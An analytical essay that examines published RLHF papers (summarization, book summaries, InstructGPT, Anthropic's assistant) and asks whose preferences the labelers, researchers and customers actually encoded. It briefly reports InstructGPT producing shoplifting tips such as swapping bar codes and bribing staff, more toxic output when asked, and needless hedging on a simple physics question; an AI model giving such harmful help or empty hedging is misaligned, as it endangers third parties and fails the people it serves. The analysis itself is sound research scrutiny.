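The researchers selected labelers partly for agreeing with them, trained them to agree, and dismissed those who did worst. Because this procedure was meant to produce a high agreement rate, the rate isn't evidence that people in general share the researchers' standard. Separating the effects of training, selection, and the labelers' existing tastes would require the agreement rate for an unselected group before training, which Stiennon and colleagues did not give. The paper's evaluations have the same problem, because labelers from the trained pool also judged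 the finished models. When they preferred the larger model's summaries to the Reddit posters' own about 70% of the time, they were applying what OpenAI's announcement calls "our definition of summary quality", and nobody asked the posters or Reddit's readers which summaries they preferred.

The labelers' own tastes still influenced the results despite this level of agreement. OpenAI reported that labelers tended to prefer longer summaries, and that the models responded by writing the longest ones allowed. Adjusting for length cut the larger model's lead from 70% to 65%. Stiennon and colleagues described the balance between length and coverage as an "arbitrary decision". The researchers had treated an unplanned preference for copying as a labeling failure in 2019, but they adjusted for the unplanned preference for length in their analysis, presumably because they objected less to long summaries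 than to copied ones.

The four reviewers who assessed *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020) for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, saw all this as a matter of data quality. In their published reports, one objected that a close relationship with labelers "cannot be a good contribution", and another found the comparison of agreement rates useful for judging how good the labels were. None asked whose idea of a good summary the labels expressed.

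### The designer's preferences

Stiennon and colleagues wrote in their discussion of broader impacts that their main motive was the benefit of "aligning machine learning algorithms with the designer's preferences". They argued that many systems optimise a simple measure that only roughly represents what the designer intends, and gave the example of YouTube's recommendations, which had promoted click-bait. They suggested that learning from human judgments might bring such systems closer to the designer's intention and to "human well-being".

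The step from the designer's intentions to human well-being assumes that the designer wants what is good for the people affected. That is true of a researcher who wants clear summaries, but it may not be true of a company whose revenue depends on how long people keep watching. A better method of carrying out that company's intentions could leave viewers worse off. Stiennon and colleagues saw part of this danger and warned that malicious actors could use the same technique to make models more manipulative.

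Elsewhere the paper sometimes describes a wider target. The concern in the introduction is AI systems that are misaligned with "what humans want them to do", and the section on the reward model moves from "human preferences" to "our labeler preferences" within two sentences. A passage on future work refers again to the designer, describing how hard it is to tell whether a system is "aligned with the human designer's intentions" when people can't easily judge its output.

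The researchers considered it fairly straightforward to decide what makes a good summary. For more complex tasks, where people might disagree about how a model should behave, they thought that researchers' labels would probably be the wrong "gold standard", and that members of the groups the technology affects should help define good behaviour and work as labelers. OpenAI's announcement repeated the warning and added that the method can train a model towards a well-defined goal but cannot determine what the goal should be.

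A developer who hires labelers from affected groups, but trains them to agree with the researchers and dismisses those who don't, will still get the researchers' standard. Stiennon and colleagues published a demographic survey of their labelers because they thought it important for labelers to include members of affected groups. Of the 21 labelers who answered, 45% were American and 30% Filipino, and none was 60 or older. But the better the labelers' training worked, the less their backgrounds could influence the summaries.

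Summaries were also probably not as simple a case as the researchers supposed. In their appendix they call the comparisons "quite difficult and subjective", and they disagreed with each other on about a quarter of them. They may have meant that everyone values the same qualities in a summary, but the wedding-dress post shows that people who agree on those qualities can still choose different summaries.

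### Objections to the researchers as a baseline

Hagendorff and Fabi (2023), in *Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback*, questioned whether researchers were good enough judges to serve as the standard. They noted that the researchers agreed with each other only 60% of the time in the 2019 paper and 73% in the 2020 paper. If "our judgments" conflict this often, they are not a single standard that a model could meet.

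The objection is strong, although the two figures don't show progress from one paper to the next, since they are nearly equal after adjusting for chance. A defender could reply that a standard can be real even if people apply it unevenly, just as teachers may give the same essay different marks whose average is still a good one. This reply works if the researchers differ because of slips of attention, but not if one consistently puts accuracy first and another essence, because the average then matches neither researcher's standard.

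Stiennon and colleagues also reported that researchers agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed with each other. Hagendorff and Fabi cautioned that groups often converge because their members want to conform, and that the agreed answer need not be better than the answers people gave before. They cited the psychologist Muzafer Sherif, whose best-known experiments had people estimate how far a point of light moved in a dark room. The light was stationary, but people's estimates converged when they made them together.

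Unlike the people judging Sherif's light, researchers comparing summaries can consult a text, so discussion can improve their judgments of accuracy. If one researcher points out that a summary mentions a sister who isn't in the post, and another changes their mind, the revised judgment is better than the original. It is less clear that discussion can improve the choice between a complete summary and a brief one, because nothing in the post settles that choice and the most confident speaker may prevail. A fair test would have researchers discuss some pairs and then judge new ones separately. If they agreed more on the new pairs, they would at least have arrived at a shared standard. Stiennon and colleagues reported no such test, but they relied little on the 95% figure. They gave it as the top of a range and used the 73% figure for their main comparison.

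The worry about conformity applies more strongly to the labelers. The researchers discussed summaries as colleagues, while the labelers discussed them in a chat room and on video calls with people who had written the guidelines and could end their contracts. Some of the 77% agreement may come from labelers who learned to predict the researchers' choice without being persuaded by it. This does no harm if the goal is to copy the researchers' judgment, but it is another reason not to treat the labels as the labelers' own preferences.

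Hagendorff and Fabi also argued that young labelers, none of them nonbinary, would probably give too little weight to information that matters to older or nonbinary people. They described the 2020 labelers as mostly in their twenties, though the survey figure was 43%, and they offered no evidence that the summaries were skewed in this way. They also rejected the idea that the choice of judges matters only for more complex tasks. They wrote that summarizing machines may come to greatly influence how people see the world, so it would be a problem if certain groups had no part in the summaries. This seems right for news, where a summary that leaves out one side's argument can be concise but misleading, though it is less pressing for a post about fleas.

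Their proposal would still keep most of the 2020 procedure. They recommended handpicking experts, such as language specialists, and training them until they agreed with each other well enough. Labelers would then practise against the experts' ratings, and the developer would discard the data of anyone whose ratings differed too much from the experts'. This might produce more consistent labels, but the labelers would still be applying someone else's standard, set by language experts instead of AI researchers.

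### What the book summaries kept

Many of the same researchers next worked on summarising whole novels. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) had a model summarise short passages, then summarise those summaries, and so on until it had covered the book. This method was a simple version of the recursive scheme that DeepMind's researchers had proposed in 2018. A labeler could judge a single step in minutes, while reading a book took more than twelve hours.

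Wu and colleagues kept almost all of the 2020 arrangements. They hired many of the same labelers, trained them in a similar way, paid them by the hour and stayed in frequent contact with them on Slack. A second labeler often reviewed the first one's work, and the first could reply. When two labelers read the same book and rated the models' summaries of it, they agreed on which was better nearly 80% of the time. This figure measures agreement between labelers, so it can't be compared directly with the earlier 77%.

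The guidelines were based on lessons from the earlier projects. To stop the drift towards long summaries, the researchers had labelers judge how well each summary used its length, so a 100-word summary could beat a 200-word one. Wu and colleagues found that length then had no significant effect on ratings. A new criterion, abstraction, favoured describing larger themes over listing events. The researchers deliberately let labelers decide how much weight to give it, so a small part of the standard was the labelers' own.

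The labelers had a narrower view of the task than before, because they judged each summary only against the text the model had been given, which was a short passage or a set of earlier summaries. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand, and the model took this to mean "her hand in marriage". The wider chapter makes clear that the request was for a dance. A labeler who saw only the passage could reasonably have approved the mistake, though a reader of the novel would reject it.

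Wu and colleagues described their target less specifically than the 2020 paper had. They wrote that they had made progress towards "what we actually care about: good summarization performance as judged by humans", and their main measure was the labelers' rating of overall quality. OpenAI's researchers had already selected and trained most of these labelers. In a closing section on broader impacts, Wu and colleagues repeated the earlier warning about defining good behaviour, this time as a question: "what or who should we align our models to?" They left the question open, reasoning that summaries were a relatively simple case.

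## Who did the InstructGPT paper say it was aligning to?

OpenAI's researchers left open whom to align their models to in their work on book summaries. Several of them returned to the question a few months later with InstructGPT, which had to handle almost any kind of request. Ouyang and colleagues answered it in more detail than the earlier papers had, in a section headed "Who are we aligning to?" They also gave shorter answers elsewhere in the paper, and the answers don't all match.

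### From "user intent" to a specific group

In their abstract, Ouyang and colleagues describe large language models as "not aligned with their users" and offer a way to align them with "user intent", but in the last sentence they write "human intent" instead. On its own, the abstract suggests a model that does what its user wants, or perhaps what people in general want.

The introduction begins with the same aim, that models should act "in accordance with the user's intention", wording that follows DeepMind's 2018 research programme. By the end of the next paragraph, the target is much narrower. The researchers write that their training fits GPT-3 to the stated preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their labelers and themselves, rather than to any wider idea of "human values". This group does not include the users. They were usually customers who had typed prompts into the Playground,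 a web page where OpenAI let customers try its models, and other people judged the answers.

Just before the section on whom they were aligning to, Ouyang and colleagues returned to the wider wording, writing that their results show RLHF to be "very effective at making language models more helpful to users". Their evidence was that labelers preferred a small InstructGPT model's answers to those of a GPT-3 model over 100 times larger. No users took part in the comparison, though the labelers may have judged well on their behalf. In the section on broader impacts, Ouyang and colleagues described the aim more exactly, as training models to do what "a given set of humans" want.

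### The people named in Section 5.2

In Section 5.2, which has this question as its heading, Ouyang and colleagues begin by noting that a model's behaviour depends on the underlying model, the fine-tuning data and the training method. They then discuss only the people who influenced the fine-tuning data, leaving out the many people who wrote the internet text GPT-3 learned from.

The InstructGPT researchers observe that papers often refer to "human preferences" or "human values". Two of them, Paul Christiano and Jan Leike, had helped establish this usage with the title of their 2017 paper. The InstructGPT paper instead describes the preferences of a set of labelers, who were influenced by their instructions, by who gave the instructions, and by receiving them "as a paid job". It doesn't explain why pay matters, but, as in the summarization work, contractors who wanted to keep the job had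 a reason to choose what the researchers would.

Labelers come first on the list because they directly produced the sample answers and rankings. They were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that labelers "disagree with each other on many examples" and gave an agreement rate of about 73%. They had called the same rate "quite high" in their methods section. The rate is high for such varied tasks, but two labelers would still choose differently in more than a quarter of comparisons, leaving no single labeler preference for a model to learn in those cases.

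The researchers named themselves next, writing that "we are aligning to our preferences". They had written the guidelines and answered labelers' questions about difficult cases, and they added that the model was therefore aligned "by proxy" to OpenAI. Their influence probably shows in one of InstructGPT's faults. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that there was "no way to accurately predict" the result. The researchers suspected that such hedging came partly from their instruction to reward "epistemic humility" (openness about uncertainty). The habit seems to have started with their own preference, which labelers applied and training exaggerated beyond what the researchers wanted.

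Other developers have been less ready to name themselves among the people they align their models to. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers describe their alignment objectives, found that many shift part of the authority to labelers, reasoning that labelers make the final choices. Ouyang and colleagues avoided what Coyne calls misattribution, at least in this section, by naming themselves and their employer.

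Customers influenced the model through their prompts. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were "implicitly aligning" to what customers, and in some cases end users, find valuable. This is a weaker sense of aligning, since prompts don't determine which answer is preferred. End users had even less influence, because the project used no data from customers' live products. Their wishes could affect the model only if a customer had them in mind while writing prompts in the Playground.

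Customers and end users can also want different things. The paper gives the example of a customer who wants a model that keeps people on its platform for as long as possible, which those people may not want. Labelers couldn't correct for this because they didn't see where an answer would appear. For instance, a labeler comparing two notifications inviting people back to an app would probably rate the more enticing one higher, since that is what the prompt requested.

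The last caveat is that OpenAI's customers did not represent all users of language models, let alone everyone the models affect. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted customers from a waitlist that had started with its own employees, which the researchers said biased the group "toward our own networks". If those networks contained many programmers and few nurses, the prompts would reflect programmers' needs, and labelling them more carefully couldn't make up for requests nurses hadn't sent.

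### A claim about one reference group

Ouyang and colleagues wanted to show that the technique can align a model to a "specific human reference group for a specific application". They said they were not claiming that any of the groups they had listed was "the right source of preferences".

Their results support much of this, since training clearly moved the model towards answers that labelers approved of. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of the same-sized GPT-3 in 85 ± 3% of comparisons. When the researchers added worked examples to GPT-3's prompt, the figure was still 71 ± 4%. But the "specific application" was a general-purpose service, with prompts ranging from story requests to text classification. The "reference group" is also hard to identify, because the labels combined the labelers' tastes with the researchers' guidelines.

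Ouyang and colleagues split their labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labelers in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by the group left out. The small gap suggests that the labelers largely shared the preferences the reward models had learned, and it eases the concern that the models overfit to individuals. But groups this similar can't show whether RLHF can align a model to one group rather than another. To show that, researchers would need to train models on two groups that differ and check whether each group prefers its own model.

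Ouyang and colleagues also argued that a more participatory process would not be enough, because it is impossible to align one system to everyone's preferences at once or to find tradeoffs that everyone endorses. This is true whenever two people want opposite things from the same answer. Some choices of group are still better than others, and the researchers didn't suggest otherwise.

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), an announcement published five weeks before the paper, reported that InstructGPT models were already the default on its API, the interface through which customers use its models. The deployed versions had learned from the same human feedback. OpenAI could show that a model can learn these people's preferences without showing that they were the right people, but making the model every customer's default requires some reason for relying on them,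 and the disclaimer in Section 5.2 doesn't give one. A defender could answer that labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 by a wide margin, so customers were probably better off with it even if a different group of judges would have been better still.

### Different models for different groups

As "one path forward", Ouyang and colleagues proposed models that developers could condition on the preferences of certain groups, or that people could easily fine-tune or prompt to represent a group. Groups with different values could then use different models.

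They gave no formula, but the Bradley–Terry model shows what conditioning would change. The score r(x, y) would become r(x, y, g), where g is the group, and the chance that a member of g prefers answer A to answer B would be

P(A over B, for group g) = σ(r(x, A, g) − r(x, B, g)).

Suppose 70 labelers from one group firmly prefer A and 30 from another firmly prefer B. A reward model that gives each response a single score can only give A a moderate lead. If the model also takes the labeler's group, g, as an input, it can give A a large lead for the first group and B a large lead for the second.

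Aligning a model to different groups' preferences would require a developer to know which group each labeler belongs to and to collect enough labels from each group. InstructGPT's data were poorly suited to this because there were only about 40 labelers and, to save money, the researchers had only one person label most comparisons. They acknowledged that collecting several labels per comparison would help identify where labelers disagree, and so where a single model is unlikely to suit them all.

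They also suggested a smaller change. When a text disproportionately affects a minority group, they wrote, "we may want" the preferences of labelers from that group to count for more. Those preferences might need much more weight. If four of 40 labelers belonged to the group and disagreed with all the others, each of their votes would have to count more than nine times as much as anyone else's for the group to outvote the rest.

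Ouyang and colleagues saw difficulties with separate models too. Someone would have to decide whose preferences to condition on, and how to ensure that every group was represented and able to opt out of harmful processes. A model made for one group could also affect people outside it. For example, a model that writes jokes to suit one community might insult people in another.

### Does "inferred user intention" fit?

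In their discussion of open questions, Ouyang and colleagues cite Gabriel's distinctions between instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values, and write that they align to "the inferred user intention for simplicity". This seems to contradict Section 5.2, where they describe the model as aligned to labelers and researchers.

The two statements are compatible if the one about intention describes what the model should serve and Section 5.2 describes whose judgments trained it. The researchers asked labelers to do their best to infer what the writer of each prompt wanted, and to skip prompts where the task was very unclear. On this reading, the model serves the user, and the labeler interprets what the user wants.

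Ouyang and colleagues warned that a labeler might misread what a user intended. One of their illustrative prompts asks for five ideas for "how to regain enthusiasm for my career". The writer could be an unhappy employee who would welcome frank advice to resign, or a developer testing a coaching app who needs ideas that suit many different users. A labeler who sees only the prompt can't tell which. The researchers tested their models on prompts from new customers, but did not report asking any customer whether labelers had understood the request.

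Describing the labelers as interpreters of the user's wishes works less well for truth and harm. Ouyang and colleagues counted staying truthful and avoiding biased or toxic text among the user's "implicit intentions". Many users want these things, but a customer who asks for a misleading advertisement does not intend it to be truthful. In that case, the researchers are attributing their own standard to the customer.

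The researchers also decided which of these aims should take priority when they conflict. During training they put helpfulness to the user first, but for the final evaluations they told labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". "Inferred user intention" therefore reasonably describes the labelers' task on an ordinary request, but Section 5.2 better describes whose judgments decided the result.

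### What changed between versions

Ouyang and colleagues posted their preprint on 4 March 2022 and published a shorter version at NeurIPS later that year. In the NeurIPS version, they kept the sentence about "a specific group of people" in the introduction but moved the rest of the discussion to Appendix G.2, probably to save space. They moved the warning that labelers may misread users and the phrase "inferred user intention" to another appendix. They still say in the main text that the labelers are "clearly not representative" of everyone the models affect.

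Most of the moved text is identical, including the disclaimer about the right source of preferences. But the researchers cut the two caveats that dealt most directly with OpenAI from the conference version: the remark that they were aligning by proxy to OpenAI, and both sentences about the waitlist. They also changed "OpenAI's customers" to "our customers" and, in the abstract, "the OpenAI API" to "a language model API". The most likely reason is that NeurIPS reviewers assess papers without knowing who wrote them, so authors have to remove identifying details. The published paper names OpenAI on its first page, though, so by then there was no need to leave these details out.

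| Point | Announcement, January 2022 | Preprint, March 2022 | NeurIPS version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelers and researchers as the target | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI as the target "by proxy" | No | Yes | Removed |
| Waitlist that began with employees | No | Yes | Removed |
| No claim to have the "right source" | No | Yes | In the appendix |
| Doubts about the average labeler's preference | Yes | Yes | Cut from the limitations |
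| Influence of OpenAI's API policies | Yes | Not in Section 5.2 | Not in Appendix G.2 |

Like the paper, the announcement uses both broad and narrow wording. It opens by describing the models as "much better at following user intentions". Under the heading "Generalizing to broader preferences", OpenAI then said that the procedure aligns models with the preferences of its labelers and "us researchers", and that this does not guarantee alignment with any broader group. It cited two tests as signs that the models had not simply overfitted to the original labelers: the test with separate groups of labelers, and another in which labelers who had produced no training data also preferred InstructGPT.

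OpenAI's announcement went further than the paper on some points. It stated that InstructGPT was "biased towards the cultural values of English-speaking people", while the paper noted only that the labelers mainly spoke English and that the data were almost all in English. The announcement also said that the preferences of an affected minority "should be weighted more heavily", while the researchers later wrote that they "may want" to give more weight to labelers from that group. It added that research already under way aimed to condition models on specific populations.

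OpenAI also listed an influence that Section 5.2 leaves out, "the preferences implicit in our API policies". These policies governed how customers could use the models, so they could affect which prompts OpenAI received. The company could therefore influence the training data independently of the researchers' guidelines and the labelers' choices.

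## How much say did labelers, researchers and customers have in InstructGPT?

Ouyang and colleagues listed the groups that influenced InstructGPT but did not estimate how much influence each had. Their methods section and appendices contain enough detail for a rough estimate. Customers supplied most of the prompts but had no say in ranking the answers. The researchers selected the labelers, told them what to count as better, and then had them rank the answers.

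### What did customers decide?

InstructGPT's training had three stages, each with a different mix of prompts.

| Stage | Training prompts | Written by customers | Written by labelers | Who or what judged the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating sample answers | 12,725 | 1,430 (11%) | 11,295 (89%) | Labelers, who wrote them |
| Fitting the reward model | 33,207 | 26,584 (80%) | 6,623 (20%) | Labelers, who ranked them |
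| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | 31,144 (100%) | None | The reward model |

A customer here is anyone who typed prompts into OpenAI's Playground, whether or not they paid. The researchers needed labelers to write prompts at the start because customers rarely gave the original GPT-3 direct instructions. Labelers based some of their prompts on uses that people had described when applying for access, so would-be customers influenced those prompts too.

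The first row makes the labelers' share look larger than it was. A labeler might write one instruction, such as to give the sentiment of a tweet, along with several worked examples, and the researchers turned these into several training items with short answers. Answers to customers' prompts made up about 22% of the sample text by length, twice their share by number. But labelers also wrote a fifth of the reward model's prompts, which is hard to reconcile with Ouyang and colleagues' mention of "a small number of labeler-written prompts" in the NeurIPS version.

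Some customers had much more say than others. The researchers capped each customer at about 200 prompts, while the average customer supplied six of the prompts for reinforcement learning. That average implies about 5,200 customers. A customer who reached the cap could have supplied more than thirty times as many prompts as the average customer.

Customers' prompts determined which tasks InstructGPT was trained on. Customers asked for a piece of writing, such as a story or an advertisement, in 46% of the prompts, asked open questions in 12%, and asked for ideas in 11%. They had sent these prompts to an earlier InstructGPT model trained only on labelers' sample answers. Customers who found that model useless for a task probably stopped using it for that task, so labelers may also have had some influence on the prompts.

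Labelers marked 7.9% of the reward model's training prompts as ambiguous. One of the paper's fictional but realistic prompts is just "start with where". Because labelers skipped the least clear tasks, customers who wrote unclear prompts had less influence than those who explained what they wanted.

### Forty people, mostly working alone

The researchers found their 40 or so labelers through Upwork and Scale AI, and kept the team small so they could communicate closely with it. If the labelers shared the work equally, each ranked answers to about 830 of the reward model's prompts. Only one person judged most comparisons, and labelers often disagreed, so many labels depended on who happened to get the prompt.

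The reward model evens out some of the differences between labelers, because it learns from many similar prompts that different people judged. A single odd choice has hardly any effect, but a consistent habit, such as favouring a formal tone, would affect all of that labeler's rankings, or about 2.5% of the data. The researchers encouraged labelers to mark answers of similar quality as tied, and left ties out of the training data.

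Nineteen labelers answered a voluntary, anonymous survey. About three-quarters were under 35, and 89% had a university degree. By nationality, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and the rest came from seven other countries. Ouyang and colleagues described the group as mostly from the United States or Southeast Asia, but Americans and Filipinos made up 39%, so the description is true only if Bangladesh counts as part of Southeast Asia. The ethnic categories in the published results included Southeast Asian and East Asian but not South Asian, which may explain the error.

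These percentages are a weak guide to the whole team because about half the labelers did not reply and each 22% represents four people. The published results also don't include the labelers' politics or religion, which may matter more than age when someone judges an answer about abortion.

### What did the guidelines leave to labelers?

The paper prints excerpts from the guidelines for the final evaluations. In them, the researchers told labelers to prefer answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless, and gave examples of each. In some places they tried to correct for American assumptions, noting that "football" shouldn't mean American football. They also decided that an answer promoting illegal activity was harmful and that an answer to "Why did Hillary Clinton go to jail?" had to reject the premise.

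The researchers told labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness before helpfulness for most tasks. Labelers could reverse this order if one answer was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes subject such as medicine or law. Each labeler decided what counted as "much" and "slightly". For borderline cases, the researchers told labelers to consider "which output would you rather receive from a customer assistant", so labelers had to imagine themselves as the customer and judge by their own preference.

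In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025), Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues call this latitude "alignment discretion" and compare it to the discretion of judges. In their example, a user feels tired, has trouble concentrating and asks why. One answer lists possible illnesses, including a brain tumour; another refers the user to a doctor; a third offers reassurance. Labelers who all value accuracy, expert advice and calm can still choose different answers, depending on which they put first.

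Buyl and colleagues examined two public datasets of safety comparisons and found that annotators often used their discretion arbitrarily. InstructGPT's labelers may have done this less often, because they had detailed guidelines and could ask about hard cases in a chat room. The researchers did not publish their comparisons with the paper, so outsiders can't measure how arbitrary the labelers' choices were. All 19 survey respondents agreed that the instructions made clear what they were supposed to do. If that was true of the whole team, the labelers disagreed mostly because of close calls, mistakes and differences of taste rather than confusion about the task.

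The researchers could also narrow this discretion at any time. They changed the guidelines during the project when the wording was confusing and as they "developed a better understanding of what we wanted to measure", so labels from different months could reflect different standards. OpenAI said in its announcement that the researchers also guided labelers through feedback on specific examples and informal conversations, which left no published record.

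### Selecting labelers who agreed with the researchers

Before hiring labelers, the researchers tested candidates on four criteria:

- **Flagging sensitive text.** Candidates marked text that could provoke strong negative feelings, including toxic, sexual, violent, judgemental and political text. The researchers compared these marks with their own.
- **Ranking answers.** Candidates ranked several answers to prompts from the API, and the researchers measured how often the rankings agreed with theirs.
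- **Writing answers.** Candidates answered a small set of sensitive prompts, and the researchers gave each answer a mark from 1 to 7.
- **Knowledge of different groups.** Candidates stated the topics and cultural groups for which they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech.

The rough cutoffs were 75% agreement for flagging and ranking and an average mark of 6 for writing. Ouyang and colleagues made the final choice of labelers from anonymised results and described it as subjective.

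Three of the four criteria measured candidates against the researchers' judgment. The researchers wanted labelers who could spot harmful output and were "sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups". The question about cultural groups served the second aim and was a reasonable substitute for hiring by demographic group, which the researchers said they could not legally do. But the flagging test could work against the same aim, because a candidate who flagged an insult the researchers had missed was scored as disagreeing with them.

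Some of this selection was ordinary quality control. Almost anyone would reject a labeler who can't recognise a threat or who ranks a nonsensical answer above a correct one. The paper doesn't report how many candidates failed, or whether those who failed had opinions in common, so we can't tell how much the test selected for skill and how much for opinion.

### Helpfulness in training, harmlessness in evaluation

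Helpfulness came first during training, but the evaluation guidelines reversed the order of priorities. A labeler whose tastes had not changed could therefore prefer one answer during training and the other during evaluation.

One sample prompt in the paper is a request for ways to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. InstructGPT responded with a list of tips, including swapping bar codes and bribing an employee. This answer was harmful under the evaluation guidelines because it promoted illegal activity. Ouyang and colleagues attributed such answers to their decision to put helpfulness first in training.

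The researchers had practical reasons for the training rule. A model that refuses harmful requests might also refuse innocent ones, and different products carry different levels of risk. The researchers once asked labelers to mark "potentially harmful" answers, but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how customers would use the text.

The training rule gave customers more influence than they had elsewhere, because labelers were to favour the answer that served a customer's request even when the request was harmful. On these prompts, the training target was closer to the customer's wishes than to the researchers' own priorities, though only because the researchers had chosen this. The effect was measurable. When the prompt asked for maximally biased and offensive text, an automatic scorer gave the largest InstructGPT model an average toxicity of 0.40 on a scale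 from 0 to 1, compared with 0.29 for GPT-3.

Labelers nevertheless preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons under the evaluation guidelines. Training and evaluation ranked priorities differently, but this did little to worsen the overall result, probably because the priorities conflicted on few prompts.

### Would other labelers have agreed?

The held-out labelers had produced no training data. They came from Upwork and Scale AI, like the training labelers, but took no screening test. Ouyang and colleagues found that these labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the training labelers did.

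This is good evidence that the model had learned more than the quirks of 40 people. But the comparison was easy, because GPT-3 often failed to attempt the task. In one sample, the prompt gives part of a recipe for stuffed zucchini and asks for a shopping list. GPT-3 continued the recipe with a baking temperature and time. InstructGPT also began with the temperature and time, but then listed the ingredients, with some invented quantities. People with very different values would prefer the second answer because it includes the list the prompt asked for.

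Held-out labelers, who were not screened, agreed with each other on 77.3 ± 1.3% of comparisons, and training labelers on 72.6 ± 1.5%. The difference is probably not due to chance. The held-out labelers may have had easier comparisons, because they judged finished models, some much better than others, while the training labelers mostly ranked several answers from similar models. A high rate within a group doesn't show that its members agree with the researchers or with the training labelers, since people can agree with each other while rejecting the researchers' view.

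In the other test, reward models trained on the choices of four of five groups of training labelers predicted 72.4 ± 0.4% of those groups' choices and 69.6 ± 0.9% of the remaining group's. (An appendix swaps the two figures, probably by mistake.) Training labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so a reward model predicted a new labeler's choices almost as well as another labeler's choices would have.

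However, everyone in all five groups had passed the screening test, so the result can't show how well a reward model predicts the preferences of people the test excluded. The appendix claims only that reward models generalise to labelers "drawn from the same set as the training labelers".

The averages could also hide a large disagreement on a few prompts. The reward model might be slightly less accurate on everything, or the 2.8-point drop might come entirely from requests for opinionated content, which made up 7.7% of the reward model's training prompts. In the second case, accuracy on those requests would have fallen by about 36 percentage points (2.8 ÷ 0.077). The paper gives no evidence that this happened, but the published averages would be the same if it had.

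### How screening could hide a disagreement

A screening test could exclude people whose disagreement would hardly show up later. As an invented example, suppose candidates belong to two groups. Group A agrees with the researchers on 80% of all items. Group B agrees with them on 80% of routine items but only 20% of contested ones, such as whether a harsh criticism of a religion is hateful.

If 30% of the items in a screening test are contested, group B's agreement rate is

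0.70 × 80% + 0.30 × 20% = 62%,

so its members fail a 75% cutoff that group A passes. If only 2% of everyday prompts are contested, group B's rate on those prompts is

0.98 × 80% + 0.02 × 20% = 78.8%,

which is almost the same as group A's 80%.

If a developer hired labelers only from group A, the model would learn group A's answers to contested questions. If people from both groups then compared the model with an older one on everyday prompts, and judged the routine prompts alike, their overall preference for the new model would differ by at most 2 percentage points. That is less than the 3-point margin of error on InstructGPT's 85% preference rate.

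InstructGPT's screening partly resembled this example. The writing test contained only sensitive items, and the flagging test included sensitive items, though the paper doesn't give their share. The ranking test used prompts from the API, so it may have been closer to everyday use, and a candidate from group B could have passed it.

Everyday prompts were probably not very contentious. Of the reward model's training prompts, 1.1% asked for a moral judgment and 7.7% for opinionated content, although labelers did not check every prompt for every category. If 1.1% of prompts were contested, group B would agree with the researchers 79.3% of the time. If every request for opinionated content were contested, they would agree 75.4% of the time, still just above the cutoff. The second case is unlikely, since some requests for opinions are as uncontroversial as asking for ten science fiction books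 to read.

The example shows that the researchers' tests would probably have missed it if they had turned away people with different views, but not that they did so. Turning them away would have made little difference to most customers, because most of their prompts were not about contested subjects. It would matter to someone who asked InstructGPT about abortion or religion, and it would matter more as people asked the model such questions more often.

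Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that more work was needed on "inputs where humans disagree about the desired behavior". Their own data could not have supported much of that work. Labelers recorded whether each answer expressed a moral judgment or denigrated a protected class, but such answers were too rare to show statistically significant differences between models. The test set had 3,196 prompts, and labelers marked 0.8% of those they checked as asking for a moral judgment. At that rate, the whole set would have contained about 26 such prompts.

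## Did Anthropic and DeepMind name a different target?

Anthropic and DeepMind, like OpenAI, were training assistants on human feedback in 2021 and 2022. Anthropic mostly let its crowdworkers decide what counted as a good answer, while DeepMind researchers wrote rules and asked people to check answers against them. A few months before it published the InstructGPT paper, OpenAI had also used stricter criteria in WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that searched the web and wrote answers with references.

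### Helpful, honest and harmless to whom?

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, defined an aligned AI as one that is "helpful, honest, and harmless". They chose these words because they were simple and memorable and seemed to cover most of "what we want from an aligned AI". They didn't specify whose understanding of these qualities counts. They came closest when they called the criteria "at least somewhat subjective" and made "those who deploy an AI" responsible for how alignment is defined, a group that would include Anthropic when it deploys its own products.

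In an appendix, Askell and colleagues gave a more general definition, in which two agents are aligned to the degree that they rank possible outcomes the same way. In this sense, an AI can only be aligned with somebody in particular. They listed users, developers and humanity as candidates but did not choose among them, and they left open how to combine several people's rankings. They thought a single AI very likely can't be maximally aligned with any two people at once. For example, if someone asks for help building a bomb to use against others, an assistant can't serve both that person and the people in danger.

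Requiring an assistant to be harmless partly settles whose interests come first. An assistant that refuses to help build a bomb puts the potential victims ahead of its user. The victims have no part in the training and are protected only because researchers made harmlessness a criterion. Askell and colleagues warned that training might involve choices that "implicitly favor or assume certain answers", and choosing that criterion seems to be one of them.

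Anthropic built its first assistant without reinforcement learning, by giving a language model a prompt of 14 invented conversations that two of the authors had written "in an ad hoc manner". The model answered in the same style, so its standard was whatever those two people thought a good assistant would say.

### Crowdworkers who interpreted the words themselves

Anthropic's researchers added RLHF in April 2022, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). They wrote that they wanted to test training techniques and did not aim "to define or prescribe" what "helpful" and "harmless" mean. Crowdworkers could mostly interpret the words "as they see fit". The researchers left honesty largely to other methods, but they told workers that "lying isn't helpful".

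In the main task, a crowdworker asked the model for help with anything that could be done in text, and at each turn chose the more helpful of two responses. These workers judged answers to their own requests, whereas InstructGPT's labelers usually had to guess what a customer had wanted. In a second task, called red-teaming, workers tried to provoke harmful answers and chose the more harmful of two responses. The researchers collected about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness.

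Most of the data came from workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's crowdsourcing site. The researchers invited only people in the United States with the site's "master" qualification. They had also tried general and international workers, whose data were considerably worse in spot checks, but they did not study the difference systematically.

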